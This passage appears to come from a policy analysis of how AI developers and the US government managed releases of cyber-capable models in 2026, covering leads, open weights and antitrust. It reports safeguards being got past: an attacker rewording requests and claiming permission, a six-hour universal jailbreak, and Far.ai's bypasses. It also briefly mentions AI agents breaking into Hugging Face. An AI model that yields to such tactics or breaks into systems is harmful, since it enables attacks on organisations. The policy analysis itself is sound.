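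*Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that rivals would have rushed to catch up whenever someone released a model like ChatGPT. If that had happened later, they would have had more computing power and better techniques, and might have moved even faster. The author was unsure which timing was worse. This argument fits a single shock such as ChatGPT better than a steady stream of launches, in which each company keeps setting a new target for the others.

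### How OpenAI revised the doctrine

OpenAI never treated iterative deployment as a promise to release everything quickly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In the 2025 statement, it said it expected some future models to be too risky for ordinary release. It said it might limit those models to trusted users, or publish tools the models had made while keeping the models private.

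These exceptions grew during 2026. In April, Altman called iterative deployment only one of OpenAI's safety strategies and wrote that society and technology "co-evolve, and that requires time". He could imagine periods when OpenAI would give users less power in exchange for more resilience, and others when developers and governments would have to solve a serious problem together before going further.

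In August OpenAI extended its caution from release to training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company now wanted stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Three days after Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should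 have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the company did not say where the first limit should be or who would check.

By late 2026, OpenAI still wanted to learn from how people used its models, but it wanted evidence of safety before releasing the largest advances. Learning from use remains a good reason to release ordinary improvements often, but it gives little support to the view that Anthropic should have opened Mythos Preview to the public in April.

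### The argument from futility

The second argument is based on rivals' progress. In late June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. US export controls were keeping Anthropic's best models off the market at the time. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning as a sign that nobody could restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users any longer.

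Uren first argues that open-weight models are already good enough for much of an attacker's work. An independent evaluation found that Kimi 2.5, a free Chinese model, was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks. Researchers are also getting better at finding bugs with models weaker than the best available.

Uren also cites the case of a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS obtained his working files. He was careless, editing his CV on the server he was attacking from, and his instructions to the models were often vague. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got past each flag by rewording his request and insisting that he had permission. Uren thinks the man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, a model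 that runs on a personal machine.

Uren concludes that no model can distinguish a criminal from a legitimate tester without information about who is asking and why, but he does not conclude that safeguards are useless. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to stop relying on strict safeguards and export bans, and to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

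Closed rivals had weakened the restriction even earlier. On 13 May, Schneier (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. GPT-5.5 was generally available, so Anthropic's restriction kept this ability from attackers only to the extent that OpenAI's safeguards did. Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing only five weeks before Schneier's report. Schneier also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well, though it needed more guidance from its user.

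Uren's evidence is strong on everyday hacking but weaker on discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the capability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. He accepts that Kimi was not as good at this. The Addis Ababa case shows what a careless man could do to 14 companies, but it offers little evidence about attacks on well-protected operating systems and browsers. Even if everyone will eventually have a Mythos-class model, the timing still matters. Uren calls tightening security across government and business "a heavy lift", and the people doing it would benefit from a few more months.

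His argument therefore has to be made separately for each capability. By June 2026, withholding help with routine break-ins was already almost pointless, but withholding the ability to write new exploits for hardened software still gained some time. The argument is also partly circular, because a developer who releases a model on the grounds that others soon will gives the next developer the same reason to release.

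### Unequal access and concentrated power

Restricting a model's release can hold back defenders without stopping attackers. In its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI criticised limiting systems with advanced cyber capabilities to a very small number of approved partners. "Attackers will not wait", it wrote. It thought these capabilities would almost certainly spread around the world, and that the open question was whether democratic countries could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage for defenders.

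But OpenAI also rejected unrestricted release. It proposed "controlled acceleration", in which many more defenders get access, with stricter identity checks and monitoring for more powerful versions. It objected to how few organisations Anthropic had chosen, not to the practice of choosing them.

The complaint is strongest for capable people outside the chosen group, such as independent researchers and the maintainers of less famous software. It is weaker for the smallest organisations. OpenAI acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not operate these models themselves, and planned to reach them through security vendors and similar intermediaries. These organisations also benefit when a Glasswing member fixes software they already use. General availability would add little for them unless someone else operated the models on their behalf.

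Restricted access also gives a lot of power to the developer or government that decides who may defend themselves with the best tools. Altman wrote in April that a handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence, and that he would much rather people held that power in a decentralised way. He repeated the concern in an August interview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered…* (2026). In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI called a future with broadly distributed power the safer one.

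OpenAI's own products only partly address this worry. Even when hundreds of millions of people can use a model, the company hosting it still controls the price and the rules and can close any account. OpenAI also has a financial reason to prefer wide access.

### The charge of publicity

Some critics suspect that a developer who calls its model too dangerous to release is mainly advertising it. Willison defended Anthropic's caution but also saw its marketing value. OpenAI met similar scepticism in September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company was considering a slowdown on safety grounds. OpenAI had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is slowing down out of caution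 or because it is short of chips.

The evidence on Mythos is mixed. A reader commenting on Schneier's post said that Stenberg, curl's maintainer, had reported that a Mythos scan of his code found one new vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. The reader thought this made Mythos a small advance over the AI tools that had already been checking curl for months. Another reader replied that an attacker needs only one flaw that the other side doesn't know about. Curl is also unusually well checked, so Mythos could find few flaws there and still find many more in neglected software.

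The AI Security Institute's comparison weakens the claim that Mythos was unique, but it gives no reason to think that the danger was invented, since a warning can be true even if the developer profits from it. Critics can reasonably ask for outside tests of a claimed capability, and give a developer more credit for a delay that hurts its business. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that pausing training and testing in September came "at a real competitive cost". If that is right, publicity is a poor explanation for the pause.

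### What follows for open-weight release

The case for iterative deployment is weakest when applied to publishing weights. Its supporters want to watch how people use a model and restrict access if something goes wrong, but a developer can do neither once users run the model on their own machines. In 2025 OpenAI said that anyone sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should first consider how a malicious user might modify them.

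A developer can justify publishing a model's weights when an equally capable open-weight model already exists, because withholding them would achieve little. This argument does not justify being the first to publish at a given capability level, and a closed rival with safeguards is not a fair comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology, but it refused none of the hazardous tasks in the test. Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity part. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across many kinds of request, though their developers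 can fix these weaknesses.

The best case for open weights is that access to restricted models is unequal. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, without having to be on a list of approved users. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated and that developers should not publish the weights of dangerous models at all. He points out that a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

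Delangue's example is a company with the engineers and computers to run a large model during an attack. Papadatos worries about organisations that will be waiting for someone else's patch. Publishing weights last, after slower defenders have had time to install fixes, can partly address both concerns. Uren would probably doubt that developers can keep to this order, since one company could break it by publishing early.

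## The case for setting release timing jointly or by government

A single company can disrupt any voluntary release schedule by releasing early, so some people conclude that somebody must set the timing for all developers. If a cautious developer waits and its rivals do not, the public gets the same capability at about the same time from another company, and waiting has changed little except who released first. Each company might be willing to wait if it knew the others would, but none can be sure of that.

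Anthropic supports giving the government power to stop releases, even though it was the first company to be ordered by a government to suspend access to its models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent process set out in law. OpenAI's 30 November proposal for safeguards at each new capability threshold would achieve little unless it bound all developers.

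### What a common pace would change

The earlier formula for how long a capability stays scarce extends easily to several rivals. Suppose a developer plans to restrict a model for six months. A closed rival, which would release without comparable safeguards, is two months behind, and an open-weight rival is five months behind. Counting from the day the first model is ready, the capability stays scarce for

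min(6, 2, 5) = 2 months.

Now suppose a government makes every closed developer wait an extra *D* months before release. The capability then stays scarce for

min(6, 2 + *D*, 5) months.

Waiting one month raises the total from two months to three, and waiting three months raises it to five. Waiting longer adds nothing, because the open-weight model is out by then. Beyond that point, a common rule can gain time only by covering more developers.

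### The US measures of 2026

The US government tried several ways of influencing releases in 2026, nearly all of them formally voluntary.

| Date | Measure | What developers had to do | What was voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order | Nothing | Giving the government a model up to 30 days early |
| 12 June | Commerce Department directive to Anthropic | Block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nothing |
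| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Starting with a few customers known to the government |
| 4 August | Review framework | Nothing | Submitting closed models for review |
| 29 September | White House accord | Nothing | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | Nothing | Hiring an outside auditor by 31 December |

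The White House had first drafted a much stronger order. The Next Web reported that the scrapped draft contained a mandatory 90-day review. AI companies objected that it would slow innovation, put them at a disadvantage against Chinese firms and set a precedent for government gatekeeping.

President Trump signed the weaker version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. Another clause rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

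The order puts the 30 days before release to the trusted partners and sets no length for the partners' stage. It therefore describes a staged release, first to the government, then to selected partners and finally to the public. News reports, including those of the Associated Press, instead usually described the 30 days as coming before public release.

This sequence affects how much time defenders have to prepare. If the review delays every closed developer by a month, the closed rival in the example releases a month later, but the partners also get the first model a month later, so they still have two months. The government gains a month to protect its own systems, but private defenders gain only if officials pass on what they learn. Trump told agencies to set up a clearing house to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and it could share this information.

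### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after the launch of Fable 5, the government forced Anthropic to restrict access to its models. An export control directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

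Officials did not explain their concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to the company, the technique essentially amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do as much without a jailbreak.

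Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would halt all new releases. It had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. The company had an obvious interest in this argument, but it had already acknowledged this limit when it launched the model.

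The government's legal authority was also uncertain. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) noted that the government had not published the directive. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, export regulations fit a hosted model awkwardly, because officials would have to treat possible access to outputs that do not exist yet as an export. The Commerce Department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

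By late June, Mythos 5 was available again to a limited group of users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

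The directive led to some concessions on security, but it did not set a common pace because it applied to one company and left GPT-5.5 publicly available.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and customer approval

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers. The administration had approved them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In public, OpenAI said that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had shared the participants' names. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that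 OpenAI proposed names and officials gave feedback.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, and nobody has reported a legal order. But the officials making the request had forced a competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

Sol also fell short of the Critical level in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The government was therefore asking for more caution than OpenAI's framework required, and it had not published the standard it was applying. OpenAI said the review process promised in the June order did not exist yet and that the limited preview was a temporary substitute. It expected to add customers the following week and to make the model generally available within weeks.

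### The framework and open-weight models

Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who attended the briefings, reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework defines neither term. During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs who does. According to Fortune (2026), officials asked for versions as close to launch-ready as possible. A review that late can test the safeguards customers will get, but it leaves little time to correct a serious fault.

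The review does not cover open-weight models. The June order defined covered models by their cyber capability and did not distinguish between open and closed models, so the exemption began with the framework. Axios reported that the document explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (Fung, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials had told US companies the same about Chinese open-weight models. The exemption may not last, as *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials at the 4 August meeting were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models.

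A voluntary review could hardly have covered Chinese developers anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said that any limits on Chinese models are a separate fight over access and procurement. The administration had earlier considered requiring US companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. It had also considered trade restrictions on the developers. These measures could reduce legitimate American use, but they could not take the weights back from an attacker who had already downloaded them.

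The exemption for American open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. In principle, a US developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which cannot be undone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it feared Chinese competition. Preventing an oligopoly is a reasonable aim for economic policy, but in the example above, the exemption leaves the five-month limit in place however long the closed developers wait.

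### The September accord

On 29 September, the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta) joined Trump in signing an accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards.

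The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball read it as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

The accord originally contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

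None of these commitments concerns when to release a model. They could still help a later agreement on timing, because a company is more likely to wait if an outsider can confirm that its rivals' safeguards meet the same standard. The auditors would have to publish comparable findings before the models came out, which the companies have not promised.

### Objections to government control

OpenAI complied in June but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become "the long-term default". It also said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. It objected to officials clearing individual customers, so it could accept a review with known rules without contradicting itself.

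David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, objected more broadly. He recalled that in 2025 Trump had described AI as a global race that America would win by favouring innovation, and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." In the same article, Axios warned that American laboratories might face a speed limit while Chinese ones did not. It cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. SaferAI's tests, by contrast, put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 a few months behind.

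If Chinese open-weight models have caught up, restricting American models prevents few attacks and mainly drives customers away from American companies. If they are several months behind, a 30-day review uses up only a small part of the American lead. Sacks's warning is therefore more convincing against open-ended approval of individual customers than against a short review with a fixed time limit. Sacks acknowledged "some truth" in the alarm over Mythos.

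Security experts disputed the facts behind the June directive. Alex Stamos, a Stanford researcher and former chief security officer of Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed it had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. His account matches Anthropic's. The government could have settled the matter by publishing its evidence, but it had not even published the directive. Stamos's criticism would not count against a similar order with better evidence.

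Other critics worry about how much discretion officials have. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, complained of an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules". Without published criteria or a way to appeal, a government can favour companies it likes. Suspicion of favouritism is hard to dismiss in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had already designated the company a national security risk after it objected to the use of AI in war.

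Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories might game any benchmark regulators used, and a classified test would be harder to game. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the test equally to all companies, and it prevents developers from planning a release around the threshold. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged Trump to release the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties, including which models it covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

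A government could publish the rules and the appeal process while keeping the test questions secret. This would address most of these critics' objections, though not Sacks's, and is close to what Anthropic asked for. Such a system would probably need an act of Congress, since the June order expressly creates no licensing power.

### Agreements among developers

Developers could try to set a common pace themselves, but their existing agreements do not cover release timing. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, its aims include safety research, best practices for development and deployment, and sharing information with governments and others. A company can follow all the forum's recommendations and still decide for itself when to release a model.

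Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so even a firm promise on timing would not have covered several of the developers most likely to release first.

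The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice lists the phased API access described earlier as an example of a safety mitigation, along with initially withholding a model's parameters from public download. Signatories must adopt suitable mitigations but can choose others from the list. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

However, the code is backed by the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models on the European market to reduce serious risks whether or not they have signed the code. Unlike the American framework, the Act applies this duty to open-weight models and foreign developers. But each developer decides what its release stages are and how long they last. Two companies could both follow the code, one with a restricted stage of six months and the other with one of a week, if each could justify its safeguards.

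### Competition law

These agreements may leave out release dates partly because competitors who set dates together risk breaking competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. Companies that jointly hold back a product deprive customers of a choice, much as they would by agreeing to limit production.

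A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers on release timing from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to do unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not allow the argument that competition itself is unreasonable. The European Commission has also acted against an agreement about technology, fining Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

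European law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring technical or economic benefits, consumers get a fair share of those benefits, and the restriction is indispensable. A short wait until every company has fixed a particular flaw would be easier to defend on those terms than an open-ended pause. Developers can share warnings about attacks or agree on test methods with much less legal risk, as long as each chooses its own release date. Sharing launch plans is riskier because companies can use them to coordinate without a formal agreement.

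A government can avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the wait itself, so that each company obeys a law instead of making a deal with its rivals. Informal encouragement from officials does not give the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme because officials had known about it and gone along. AI companies would therefore be unwise to treat a "morally binding" accord as permission to agree on release dates.

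The Defense Production Act already provides a narrower route. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies after finding a possible direct threat to national defence, and it gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agreement on AI releases would need a similar finding and would protect the companies only under US law. Developers can also lobby Congress together for a mandatory waiting period, because US courts generally protect joint lobbying even for laws that would restrict competition.

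## How long a lead lasts

Delaying a release, whether by choice or by law, protects people only while nobody else offers the same capability. In 2026, evaluators published several estimates of how long that period lasts, ranging from about two weeks to seven months. The estimates vary so much partly because people use "lead" to mean three different things.

### Three kinds of lead

A developer's lead over its nearest closed rival lasts until that rival's hosted model can do the same work. Evaluators measure the lead by running both models on the same tasks and comparing their release dates. The rival can keep safeguards on its model, so attackers benefit from the end of the lead only if they can get past those safeguards.

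The lead over the best open-weight model ends when people can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. This is usually the lead that matters for a plan to keep a dangerous capability scarce. Evaluators measure it by finding the older closed model whose results are closest to those of the new open-weight model, then counting the months between the two releases.

A lead over the trend does not involve a particular rival. Researchers draw a line through the best scores of earlier models and work out when the line would have reached the new model's score. If the best score normally rises by *s* points a month and a new model scores *x* points above the line, it is

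*x* / *s*

months ahead of trend. A model 9 points above a line that rises 1.5 points a month is six months ahead. This tells us how surprising the model is, but it predicts a rival's arrival only if the rival keeps to the trend. A company working on similar methods may make the same jump within weeks.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of the two. AISI used 95 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%.

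AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts without a password and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had finished. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was "disappearing faster than expected".

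However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It later received a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed this simulated attack on an industrial control system.

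Anthropic had given its Glasswing partners the newer version of Mythos, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and estimated that the released Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The difference, adjusted for release dates, gives Mythos Preview a lead of roughly three and a half months over GPT-5.5, though the overlapping intervals make this estimate imprecise.

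Epoch AI also noticed that both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests in the first comparisons, so those tests could not show which model was better. Harder tests of exploit writing had since come out, and they showed a difference between the two.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same split when it compared both models with a Chinese one. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

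Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its ability to write exploits. GPT-5.5 had matched it at security puzzles but not at writing exploits, so the argument that OpenAI had made the restriction pointless by early May is weaker than it looked at the time.

OpenAI caught up later. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scores 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, against 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Most of the tests in that index measure exploit writing, so Anthropic's lead over its nearest closed rival on that skill lasted longer than 16 days and at most about five months.

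The end of such a lead matters less if the rival's safeguards work, but those on GPT-5.5 were unreliable. The Decoder reported that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a single jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

### How far open-weight models trail

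AISI published its first public estimate of the open-weight lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to someone with ten years in security. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier.

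AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025. It treated the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had few of them. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

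CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Both institutes judged GLM-5.2 similar to closed models released before April. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 provided early evidence on this in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

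Kimi K3 was much further behind on exploits. The most serious kind lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The best models produced such exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 produced none.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and it came much closer. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in warning about open ones, but others have also found strong abilities in GLM-5.3. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, got it to attack six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. AsiaOne's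 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leaders.

On 2 June, Anthropic estimated that other companies would reach Mythos class in 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 belongs in that class, the first open-weight model reached it in less than two and a half months. An organisation that joined Project Glasswing in early June had that long to prepare, plus however long Z.ai held back the weights.

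### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated the lag for general ability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry gave a longer figure for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Published | Evaluator | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Average of the best models | 3 months |
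| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row is not evidence that open-weight models fell further behind after July. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on the cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Epoch AI seems to have counted back to those models from October. Counting from GLM-5.3's announcement in August instead gives a lag of about four to five months, similar to AISI's and CAISI's figures. Under Epoch AI's method, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and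 then it drops suddenly.

A developer planning a release needs to know how long it will take an open-weight model to match the one it has just finished. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on an online forum, distinguishes predicting this lag from measuring past ones. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on one measure after 4.3 months, but nobody could have known that figure when o1-preview came out.

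Even with hindsight, the length of a lead depends on what counts as a match. If one complete run of The Last Ones is enough, Kimi K3 ended Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models after about three and a half months. By Anthropic's looser standard of strong ability to build exploits unaided, GLM-5.3 ended it after a little over four months. On Epoch AI's index, the lead continued into October, more than six months after the announcement, because no open-weight model had reached 165.

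The measured gap also depends on the test. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%, which suggests no lag. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. CAISI's result is more believable because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is "a product of a particular era", so no single set of tests is suited to measuring the gap over its whole history.

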